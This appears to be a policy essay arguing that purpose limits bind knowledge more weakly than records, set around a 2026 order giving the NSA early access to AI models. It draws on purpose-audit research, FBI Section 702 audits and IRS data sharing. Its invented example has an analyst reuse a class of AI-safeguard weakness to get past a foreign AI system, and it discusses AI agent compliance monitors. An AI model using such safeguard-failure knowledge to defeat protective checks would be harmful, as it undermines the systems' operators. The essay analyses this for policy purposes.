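# Why purpose limits on knowledge are weaker than limits on data

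## Purpose limits and the testing of AI models by security agencies

A purpose limit is a rule that people who already have information may use it only for stated purposes. It differs from a secrecy rule, which governs who may learn the information.

The best-known purpose limit on data is in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with them. A shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel cannot pass it to an insurer that wants to set premiums by neighbourhood. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest generally count as compatible purposes. The regulation covers only automated processing and filing systems, so what the delivery clerk remembers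 about the customer is largely outside it.

Intelligence agencies also work under purpose limits. In January 2014 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which allowed US agencies to use communications collected in bulk only against six kinds of threat: espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, threats to US or allied forces, and transnational crime. The directive expressly barred them from using the material to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage.

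Both rules were written with records in mind. A record is information in a file, log or database, which someone can tag, copy, query and delete. Knowledge here means what a person or a trained system can still use after the records are gone. Law, finance and espionage have long faced the question of whether a purpose limit can restrict knowledge as firmly as it restricts records. The question has become pressing in AI because developers now give security agencies early access to their models for defensive work, and the people who do that work gain knowledge from it.

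### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives the leading technical role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. This makes the NSA a dual-mission agency, one that both protects systems and breaks into them. Even a single department, the cybersecurity directorate, works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

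Section 3(a) of the order provides for a classified benchmarking process to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Section 3(b)(ii) makes this access subject to several protections, including "use, and nondisclosure requirements".

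The only purpose limit on this access in the order itself is the word "use". The section does not list permitted uses or confine the agencies to defence. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the review window as time for agencies to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". Section 5(c) states the standard disclaimer that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. A developer that suspected misuse of its test results therefore could not sue under the order alone and would need to rely on a contract or some other law.

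Any real limit would therefore have to be in the framework or in agreements made under it. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is not classified, but the White House did not publish it. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the matter (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-October the text was still not public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

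President Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord in late September, but it does not limit what an agency does with what it learns. As Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight.

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. The article also cites reports that the agency is already experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos model, both on the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in foreign ones.

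Developers seem to have little leverage to insist on narrow terms of use. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. It points out that on 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public, and that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, but a company that saw this happen to a competitor still has reason not to haggle over terms.

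Anthropic had already negotiated over a purpose limit, though on a tool rather than on information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in contract talks early that year, the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's Claude model for "all lawful purposes", while the company wanted to exclude certain uses. When Anthropic refused to yield, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can at least try to refuse a forbidden request, but it has no comparable control over what an analyst has learned from the model.

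The order also names no outside body to check what happens to the test results. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, but that proposal concerns the quality of the tests rather than what happens to their results.

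### News since October

The clearest public case so far of developers passing a sensitive finding (a conclusion reached by testing a model) to the government is one that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

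The NSA had called on 2 December for a faster move to those newer standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked that call to papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had released earlier that week, but in their statement the companies treat the papers as unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported privately. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published a day after the statement, said without naming sources that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had asked the companies to pause this line of mathematical work.

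A weakness in widely used encryption is as useful to people who want to read other people's messages as to people who want to protect their own, and the NSA employs both. Locking up the papers limits who can study the method, but some officials have already heard that a weakness exists and roughly where it lies, which is a useful hint for a skilled code-breaker even without the details. The public does not know how much detail the companies handed over, or on what terms. There is also no public evidence that anyone at the NSA has used the information offensively. The agency's visible response was defensive, which was sensible because a weakness loses much of its value once people stop relying on the affected system.

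### What changes hands

Testing of this kind passes at least four things to an agency, and a purpose limit has a different grip on each.

- Access to the model. As Defense One notes, "access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, runs a copy inside a government environment, or receives access for security tests of classified networks. If the company runs the service, it can keep logs and cut the agency off. Parts of the NSA did temporarily lose access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute.
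- Transcripts, meaning the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Because the benchmarks are classified, the agency has good reason to keep these on its own machines, where the developer cannot see them.
- Test results. These include scores, but also findings about what kinds of task a model can do and how its safeguards fail. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.
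- Vulnerability reports. Section 2(d) of the order sets up a clearinghouse, with the NSA among the agencies involved, to find and validate flaws in software and to coordinate the patches. Until a patch is in place, a report that helps one person to close a hole would help another to climb through it.

Most of what an agency learns from testing AI models exists as records. The agency can store them in a restricted system, log every query and delete them all on an agreed date. If the reports in the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) are right, the government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its civilian testing body, to stop publishing its model test results, so less of this information now reaches the public. That matters for purpose limits because remembering a finding gives an analyst a special advantage only when the public cannot read it.

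### An invented example

In this invented example, an analyst at a dual-mission agency spends three months testing an unreleased model under an agreement that allows the results to be used only for defence. (This term is an assumption, because no published document shows that real agreements contain it.) She finds that the model's safeguards fail on tasks with a certain general structure. After more work, she concludes that the cause is a common way of training models rather than a slip by this one developer, which means she has found a class of weakness. Everyone keeps to the agreement. She writes up the finding, the developer repairs its model, and the agency deletes the transcripts and the report on schedule.

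Two years later she joins an offensive unit. Her new team wants to get past an AI system that guards a foreign network. A different developer built this system, but probably by similar methods. The team could try dozens of approaches. She suggests starting with tasks of that general structure, and that works.

She has made derivative use of restricted information, which means using it as a lead, a hint or a reason to look somewhere, without citing or copying it. She did this without opening a restricted file, and she has none left to open. She may not be aware of it, because after two more years in the field the idea may feel to her like ordinary professional judgement. Some of it may be, since other researchers could have published something similar in the meantime. An auditor with perfect logs from both jobs would see that she once tested a model and later made a good suggestion, but could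 not tell from the logs whether the test led to the suggestion.

The repair to the original model did not help either. A patch closes a particular hole, while she remembers a type of hole.

### The argument in numbered steps

The case against relying on purpose limits for knowledge rests on five premises.

1. A purpose limit binds only so far as someone can prevent the forbidden use, refuse it, or trace it to the user afterwards.
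2. To use a record, a person has to open, query, copy or send it, and a system can check each of these operations.
3. To use knowledge, a person need not do anything that a system could check.
4. An agency can delete a record, but it cannot delete what a person knows.
5. Knowledge combines with whatever else its holder knows, and it moves when the holder changes jobs.

Purpose limits bind knowledge more weakly than they bind records. The first three premises provide most of the support for this conclusion. The other two explain why the difference persists after a project ends. The analyst's agency could empty its servers, but she took the finding with her and combined it with two more years of experience.

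Each of the premises can be disputed. On the first, most analysts probably obey rules because they think they should, whether or not anyone is checking, and this affects how much misuse to expect. But conscience protects records as well as knowledge, and records also have the checks, so limits on knowledge are still weaker. A stronger objection, to the second premise, is that a system that can check an operation may not do so, or may fill a log that nobody reads. Limits on records are then weaker than they look, and the gap narrows. The fourth premise needs qualifying because people do forget, and they lose details sooner than the general idea. A stolen copy of a report can do more damage than a fading memory of it. The premise still rules out forgetting on request, at an agreed date, in a way that someone else can confirm. Whether it holds for AI systems that do an analyst's work is a separate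 question, since an operator can restore a program to an earlier state.

The premises do not show that nobody can ever enforce a purpose limit on knowledge, though people easily move from the comparative claim to this absolute one. Under the third premise, a person *need not* do anything checkable to use what she knows, but she may still do so often. Knowledge hurts people only when someone acts on it, and in a large agency actions tend to leave records, because someone approves the operation, someone builds the tool, and someone writes down why the team chose this route over the others. An agency could also have kept the analyst out of the offensive unit for a time, or off operations against that kind of system. Such measures have drawbacks and may fail, but they are still ways to enforce a purpose limit.

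A developer's response should depend on whether limits on knowledge are unenforceable or only weaker than limits on data. If they were never enforceable, the use requirements in section 3(b)(ii) would not constrain how analysts use what they learn, and a developer that feared offensive use could protect itself only by withholding access, and so losing whatever the defenders would have found. If the limits are only weaker, the developer can still hand over the model, but it should ask who will do the testing and where those people will work afterwards, as well as about logs and deletion dates.

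## When a purpose limit binds

The argument's first premise is that a purpose limit binds only so far as someone can prevent the forbidden use, refuse it, or trace it to the user afterwards. Testing it requires saying exactly what it means to use information for a purpose, and how a purpose limit differs from the other limits that usually come with it.

### Limits on access, disclosure, retention and purpose

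Most rules about sensitive information combine several limits. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) describe a tool that checks whether AI agents follow their privacy policies. To check a policy, they split it into the data a company collects, the conditions for collecting them, its purposes for processing them, the third parties that receive them, and how long it keeps them. They read OpenAI's policy as allowing the company to collect a user's location, use it to give more accurate answers, and share it with hosting providers. Chats have a retention limit of 30 days.

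An access limit on the results of an AI model test determines who may open them, a disclosure limit whom those people may tell, and a retention limit when the agency must delete its copies. A purpose limit determines what people may do with the results once they have them, and someone can break it while obeying the other three. The analyst in the invented example had permission to see the finding, and her agency deleted the files on time. Telling her new team where to start might have broken a strict nondisclosure rule, but if she had worked alone, she would have broken only the purpose limit.

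Executive Order 14409 also separates these limits. The text in the Federal Register lists requirements on use apart from those on nondisclosure, confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and sets no limit on retention.

Somebody could in principle observe a breach of any of the other three limits, such as an opened file, a sent message or a copy still on a disk. But a breach of a purpose limit can look exactly like compliance, because the two may differ only in why a person acted.

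### Purpose as part of a plan

Three computer scientists, Tschantz, Datta and Wing, proposed an exact definition in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to further that purpose, whether or not the action succeeds. A doctor who sends a scan to a specialist to treat a patient does so for treatment even if the specialist finds nothing.

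Earlier work had mostly looked at whether an action actually furthered the purpose. Tschantz and colleagues compared this definition with one based on planning, in a survey about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. They kept the answers of 187 people who had read the stories carefully. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned only to cut costs but the patient was successfully treated anyway, 71% said the worker had broken the rule and 24% said the worker had obeyed it. The results clearly favour the planning definition, although the stories explicitly mentioned plans, which may have made people more likely to choose it.

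To make the definition usable, Tschantz and colleagues model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions under uncertainty. The model contains the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. Later scores count for less than immediate ones. The best plan has the highest expected total score and must not contain steps that add nothing.

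An auditor builds such a model for the permitted purpose, works out everything a perfect planner could do in it, and compares this with the log of the person's actions. If no best plan for the permitted purpose could have produced the log, the person broke the rule.

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He may send records to the practice only for treatment. In the model, an X-ray lets him diagnose the patient immediately 90% of the time. Otherwise he needs the practice's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was enough for a diagnosis, but he sent it to the practice anyway. Sending it only delays the diagnosis, so no best plan for treatment includes that step, and the auditor has found a violation.

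If the X-ray was unclear, the referral is the best step both for treating the patient and for earning the fee. The log is the same either way, so the auditor cannot tell which motive the physician had. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone complied with a purpose limit, although an auditor can sometimes prove that someone broke one.

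The wording of a rule affects what an audit can prove. Under "Use this only for defence", as under the hospital's rule, behaviour that fits no defensive plan is a violation, but behaviour that fits one is inconclusive. Under "Do not use this for offence", an audit can show compliance if the behaviour fits no offensive plan, but it can't show a breach, because behaviour that fits an offensive plan may also fit a defensive one. A developer that wants to be able to show a breach should therefore ask for the first wording.

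Both wordings become harder to apply when a person has several purposes at once. Tschantz, Datta and Wing accept in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier version of the same work, that most people have several purposes and that it can then be unclear which one an action serves. This is likely to be common at a dual-mission agency, where a single exercise against a copy of a foreign system may train both defenders and attackers.

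### Planning as though ignorant

Unlike the physician's referral, which others can see, derivative use happens in someone's head. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) extended their definition to cover derivative use, so that a person uses information for a purpose if the information enters the planning for that purpose.

Tschantz and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. The network may consult its database for other reasons, and the database returns gender as part of a larger record. A log of lookups therefore does not show whether the network used the gender field. The model must now include what the planner believes and how new observations change those beliefs, so they switch to a *partially observable* Markov decision process.

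They reason that using information means acting on a distinction. To model a planner who does not use gender, they treat any two observations that differ only in gender as the same observation, and work out the best plan under this simulated ignorance. The network can show one of three advertisements. The first is worth 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the third is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and the second is worth 7 for anyone. A network that knows the visitor's gender can always earn 9. A network that does not know, and thinks women and men equally likely, expects (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 from the first or third advertisement and 7 from the second, so it should show everyone the second. If the network keeps showing women the first, it is not following the best plan for a planner who does not use gender.

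Tschantz and colleagues distinguish two senses of obeying such a rule. In the stricter sense, which they call cognitive, a person must have chosen her plan as though she were ignorant. In the weaker, behaviourist sense, her actions need only match a best plan for someone ignorant, whatever she was thinking. An auditor can test only the weaker sense, by checking each logged action and flagging any that was definitely worse than the best one available to an ignorant planner.

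A flag always means that the person did not follow a best plan based on the permitted information. But she may have had another purpose, used the forbidden information, understood the situation differently from the auditor, or planned badly. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence about her thinking. For example, an unflagged network might show everyone the second advertisement because that advertiser pays a kickback.

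Bad planning seriously complicates an audit of a human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not reveal which part of it comes from a person's goals and which from the way she plans. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The observer needs assumptions about people that do not come from watching them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses how even perfect planners can be indistinguishable, since different goals may lead to the same best behaviour. An auditor has an easier task than someone trying to discover an unknown goal, because she starts with a permitted purpose and asks only whether the behaviour fits it. If it does not fit, she still has to rule out an honest mistake.

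Someone can also smuggle information out through a choice between equally good options. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. An ignorant planner might have picked either version, so each choice passes the audit, but anyone who sees the version can work out the visitor's gender. An auditor could catch this by comparing many visitors. Tschantz and colleagues also suggest making the network commit to one version before it looks anything up. An offensive team could similarly write down its plan before anyone with restricted knowledge joins.

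### Two targets

A simpler example shows when an audit of this kind can reveal that an attacker used what he knew. He can attack target X or Y, and he picks whichever is worth more to him. During earlier defensive work he learned of a weakness in X, under a rule that forbids using that knowledge to attack. Y is worth 5 to him.

| | Value of X without the finding | Value of X with the finding | Choice without the finding | Choice with the finding |
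|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 8 | Y | X |
| Case 2 | 6 | 8 | X | X |

In the first case the finding changes his choice, so an auditor who knows these values and sees him attack X has good evidence that he used the finding. In the second case he attacks X either way, so an auditor who sees only the choice cannot tell whether he used it. He has obeyed the behaviourist version of the rule, but whether he obeyed the cognitive version depends on what went through his mind.

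In general, the finding changes the choice only if it raises the value of X from below that of Y to above it. Even in the first case, the attacker has an innocent explanation for the switch if he can plausibly say that he thought X was worth 5.5 on public information alone. To rule this out, the auditor would have to know the value of X to within one point, and the attacker may know more about that value than anyone else.

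The second case matters even though he would have attacked X anyway. There is little misuse to worry about if a finding changes nothing that anyone does, but this one raises the value of X to the attacker from 6 to 8, perhaps because the attack is now faster or more likely to succeed. That is a real loss for the people who depend on X. A more detailed log would help by showing an auditor how he attacked X, and not only that he did. She could then ask whether someone without the finding would have started with that method. If several methods looked equally promising, she still could not tell whether he had used the finding.

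The auditor could learn more by controlling what people know. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied how to find out whether a website uses a piece of information when outsiders cannot read its code. They proved that no method based only on inputs and outputs can establish this with certainty, because a system that ignores the information might happen to produce the same outputs. Randomised experiments can still show that the website very likely uses it. A researcher creates many fake visitors, gives a random half of them some characteristic, and checks whether the two halves see different advertisements.

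This works less well on analysts. An agency could brief a random half of a group and compare their later choices with those of the other half. That might show that briefed analysts tend to use what they heard, but not that a particular analyst did so in a particular case. An agency also can't erase an analyst's memory and have him choose again. Planted information, however, can point to one person. Tschantz and colleagues mention the "barium meal", in which investigators give each suspected leaker a different version of a secret and see which version appears in the newspapers. Similarly, if an attacker targets a weakness that exists only in his own briefing, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But false findings in a defensive test report would also mislead the defenders.

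A person may also use a finding without thinking of it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) deals with the equivalent problem in computer programs. A program that never touches the protected information can still compute an intermediate result closely associated with it, as when a postcode stands in for ethnicity. If that result affects the output, the paper counts it as use by proxy. Its method analyses the program to find such steps, and a human then judges which of them are inappropriate. The analyst's hunch about where to start was a proxy in this sense, but nobody could examine the steps that led her to it.

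### Confinement, mediation and accountability

Because motives are hard to observe, cryptographers restrict actions instead. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, ask what it would take to prove that a secret, such as a key or a payment credential, works only for a stated purpose. They answer that a mechanism can detect "operations, not reasons". A $50 payment to a merchant may settle an invoice or be a bribe, and cryptography cannot distinguish the two.

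They therefore distinguish the operations a mechanism permits from those the issuer intended to allow. A team might give its build server a key that should sign only one project's software. If the mechanism checks only that a file's name starts with the project's name, it will also sign malware with a suitable name. The signature scheme is as secure as before, but the limit has failed because the permitted set is larger than the intended one. Both sets derive from a human purpose, which whoever writes the rule has to translate into operations.

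Mittal and Thakkar describe three regimes for enforcing a limit. Under confinement, a forbidden operation is computationally infeasible, so nobody has to be trusted to stop it. Under mediation, a trusted component, such as a hardware module that holds the key or a server that checks each request, blocks the operation. Under accountability, the operation is possible, but it leaves a trace that identifies the person responsible.

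One payment token combines confinement, mediation and accountability. A user might give an assistant a token to pay one invoice of at most $50 to a certain merchant this week. The assistant can make a narrower version, say for $20, and pass it to a subcontractor. This version is confined because the subcontractor cannot turn it back into a $50 token. The merchant mediates the payment by checking its amount, date and recipient. The token also provides accountability, because if somebody spends it twice, the bank can use the two payments together to compute which account withdrew it. The trace leads to that account even if the subcontractor cheated.

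Accountability in this technical sense means only catching people who use a token too often, on the assumption that each use was for a permitted operation. Mittal and Thakkar leave open how to trace uses of a trained model outside its purpose, so the part of the first premise about tracing forbidden use goes beyond what they prove. In practice, such tracing would rely on logs, planted information and inferences about plans.

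Section 5 of the paper covers what happens once somebody holds readable data, or plaintext. Mittal and Thakkar call this the release problem. A hospital can give an analytics firm a key that decrypts patient records, but once the firm has the plaintext, no key can take it back. They do not claim to prove that limits after release are impossible, since a proof would need a formal model of release. They see two remedies. A trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs a program sealed off from its owner, can keep the plaintext inside a boundary where a checker controls it. Without one, only accountability after the fact is left. The hospital can also avoid releasing the records. With functional encryption, the firm could use its key to compute an infection rate without seeing any patient's record. The cryptography still cannot limit what the firm does with the infection rate.

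A finding is released when an analyst reads it. An agency can delay that by showing her scores instead of transcripts, but somebody has to understand a weakness to repair it, and that understanding is the sensitive part. Once she has it, no checker can keep her from using it in her reasoning. A checker can still screen what she does next, but would be no better able than the auditor in the invented example to tell where her idea came from.

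The first premise is accurate as an account of enforcement, but enforcement binds a purpose only as well as someone has translated that purpose into operations, because prevention and refusal act on operations and tracing starts from them. Some purposes translate well. In their 2012 paper, Tschantz and colleagues ran their audit method on simulated logs to decide when a physician who may read records only for treatment may read those of people who are not currently patients. When the chance of seeing a given person next was 1 in 10,000, reading the record had to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature before it counted as the better plan. A hospital could turn this into a rule against reading the record unless the person is much more likely than average to need care. The rule would replace a limit on purpose with a limit on access, which the hospital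 can check.

A "defence only" limit is hard to turn into a workable rule because probing a model for weaknesses involves much the same operations whether the aim is to repair it or to break into a similar one. A similar difficulty arises in European law over whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose. Mittal and Thakkar accept that this is a judgement about context, which their scheme cannot make.

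### What an observable operation adds

One objection is that purpose is hidden for data too, since nobody can see why a physician opened a file. If a mechanism cannot detect reasons, limits on records might seem no stronger than limits on knowledge.

An operation on a record can be useful evidence, or a chance to intervene, even when the motive is hidden. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for a customer-service agent. Its policy ties each of the agent's tools to a declared purpose and specifies which data that purpose requires. The monitor is meant to catch marketing emails sent without consent, data sent for undeclared analytics, requests for a government ID to process a refund, and the recall of an address that the customer had asked the company to erase. None of these checks requires knowing anyone's motive.

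Such a check can establish only a narrow claim. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related system that issues a short-lived certificate when a user's request justifies an action. The certificate supports that one decision but does not prove that every later use of the returned data fits the purpose.

A narrow check still helps. The operation comes before the use, so a system can refuse it in time. If the system allows it, the operation has a date and a name attached, so a reviewer can ask that person to explain it and compare the explanation with the facts. For example, the physician may say that he needed a second opinion when the X-ray was in fact clear. The absence of an operation is also evidence, because someone who never opened a file, and never heard from anyone who did, probably did not use it.

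With knowledge, the only such event may be the moment of exposure. If the physician had remembered the patient's name and condition and telephoned her from his practice, instead of sending the record there, the hospital's log would show only that he had treated her, which was his job. The advertising network can also remove the gender field before the record reaches the program that picks advertisements, so the program picks them without that information. An agency cannot remove a fact from an analyst's memory. It can only ask her to plan as though she did not know it, and courts have had to consider whether people can do that.

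The objection is still right that a purpose limit on data is stronger only as long as the use requires the record. Once a person has read and understood the record, the limit on what she does next is a limit on knowledge, however well the agency guards the file. Limits on data therefore have the largest advantage where machines process the data and few people see it, as in a payment system, and the smallest where analysts read everything closely, as they do when they test a model for weaknesses.

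## How limits on records are audited, and where audits fail

The argument's second premise is that a person has to open, query, copy or send a record to use it, and that a system can check each of these operations. For two kinds of sensitive record, intercepted messages and tax files, US courts and inspectors have closely studied whether agencies make these checks and what the checks catch.

### From tag to deletion

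The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) describes how an agency like the NSA could control the use of the data it collects. In this design, analysts can reach the data only by sending queries to a program called the guard. The guard refuses queries that break the rules, returns results for the others, and records everything in a log that analysts cannot alter.

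The controls start with a purpose tag, a label on each record that states what people may use it for. Tags are part of mediation, in which a trusted checker refuses forbidden operations, because a tag does nothing until the checker reads it. The NSA developed a database called Accumulo that can tag each item with who may see it. The National Research Council points out that such tags cannot enforce a rule like "trace contacts for at most two hops", because that rule limits what an analyst does with the data rather than who sees it. A "defence only" tag has the same problem until someone translates it into a list of people or operations.

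A purpose limit is usually translated into an access permission, which is also a form of mediation. The permission stops outsiders and people who have changed jobs. In the invented example, it would have blocked the analyst if she had tried to reopen her old report after moving to the offensive unit. It would not have stopped a colleague who still had the right job but wanted the report for a purpose the limit didn't allow.

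Many systems ask for a stated reason for each query. This is mediation if someone must approve the reason before the results appear, and accountability if the system only stores it for a reviewer to check later. It helps to record the reason when the query is run. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) notes that FBI staff may no longer remember why they ran a search when reviewers ask about it weeks or months later.

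Access logs support accountability because they can reveal when an analyst keeps looking up the same private person, but only if somebody reads the logs. According to the National Research Council, people seldom look at the long security logs that operating systems write.

Reading a whole log takes a lot of work, so reviewers often check a sample. If they check a random 5% of queries, they have a 5% chance of seeing someone's single improper query, and a 64% chance of seeing at least one if that person runs 20. Sampling is therefore much better for measuring how common errors are than for catching someone who breaks the rule once, even though one improper query may be enough to learn about a model's weakness.

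Deletion is closest to confinement, because nobody can query data that no longer exist. If the data are encrypted, an agency can make every encrypted copy useless by destroying the key. Proving deletion is harder, because an inspector who watches the agency destroy the key still can't tell whether somebody saved a readable copy beforehand. The best evidence of that is a complete log of what left the system, so the proof depends on how reliable the log is.

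An agency can test these controls in advance. According to the National Research Council, the only practical way to do this is to submit forbidden queries to the running system and check that the controls detect them.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in touch with those targets. The FBI receives part of this material and can search it for an American by name, telephone number or email address. Each search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts, and be no broader than necessary. Reviewers have spent years checking whether the FBI obeys this purpose limit on records.

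Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under a one-year approval that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court gave in March, while Congress debates whether to restore the law (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the standard | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
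| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 9.4% | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in; lawyers approve large batches; users explain their reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% | Searches for politicians, journalists and similar people need special approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – | Users must give the reason before the search runs; repeated negligence brings heavier penalties |
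| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) | A new law requires approval and an audit of almost every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – | The FBI moves to downgrade its internal audit office |

The counts from 2022 onwards are the government's own, from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the failure rates are the inspector general's. The 2021 count is from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a critical analysis. It also reports that the FBI later switched from counting every search to a figure that roughly reflects the number of Americans searched for, so the fall since 2021 is real but smaller than the counts suggest.

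Early on, staff ran improper searches on members of Congress, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and, in one batch, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The surveillance court recorded roughly 300,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2021, according to The Record.

Justice Department reviewers saw improper searches rising from about 2016. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as implemented, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The FBI began asking for written reasons in 2019, but large violations continued for two more years. The audits made it possible to count the breaches, which allowed the court to challenge them, but did not prevent further ones.

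Most of the reduction in violations seems to have come from controls applied before a search runs. Before 2021, searches included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so many staff searched that data without knowing it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General could not measure the exact effect of each reform, but found that reversing this default had a major impact. Batch searches produced tens of thousands of violations from 2019 to 2021. Since lawyers began approving every batch search in September 2023, reviewers have found only two searches within batches that failed the standard. The audits deserve some of the credit because the court and the Justice Department learned from them which controls to demand.

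In the first year under the 2024 law, reviewers checked about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. They found that 127 broke some rule, including 68 that failed the search standard. Typing errors accounted for 37 of those 68, another 13 lacked a filter that should have narrowed the search, and only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The latest official compliance rate is 98.9%.

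Close auditing can also deter legitimate searches. Several officials told the inspector general they feared that staff were avoiding such searches and so missing threats, and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". An agency that audited every look at an AI vulnerability report might similarly discourage the defenders who need to read it.

### Tax records given to immigration authorities

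In the tax case, a court counted the breaches. US law keeps tax information confidential, but section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code lets other agencies obtain some of it for non-tax criminal investigations. The officers who receive it must be personally working on the investigation and may use it only for that purpose. Their agency's request must already give the person's name and address and explain why the information is relevant.

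In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under this rule. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supplied about 47,000. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington halted the sharing in November. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without making sure ICE's requests met the legal conditions. In a separate case the same week, an appeals court declined to block the agreement itself.

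The judge could give such a precise number because both the request and the reply were on record. ICE's request listed what it already knew about each person, and the IRS had a record of the addresses it sent back. She relied on a sworn declaration about the exchange from the IRS's chief risk and control officer. If an IRS employee had told an ICE officer in conversation where a few people lived, there would have been no records to count.

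But the finding came about six months after the IRS sent the addresses, and it concerned only whether the IRS should have released them. It did not establish whether an ICE officer then used an address for a criminal investigation, as the law requires, or to find someone for deportation. The request and reply cannot show which, because both were complete before any officer acted on an address.

The challengers also needed a law they could sue under, and Executive Order 14409 does not give developers one.

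### False entries and missing logs

A stated reason helps a reviewer only if it is true and specific. The FBI first let staff pick a reason from a drop-down menu, and the court doubted that this amounted to a written statement of facts. The FBI also reported that, over three months, it had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity". Some staff used workarounds to read search results without giving a reason. One employee's search for an American met the standard, but the employee labelled it a search for a foreigner to avoid explaining it.

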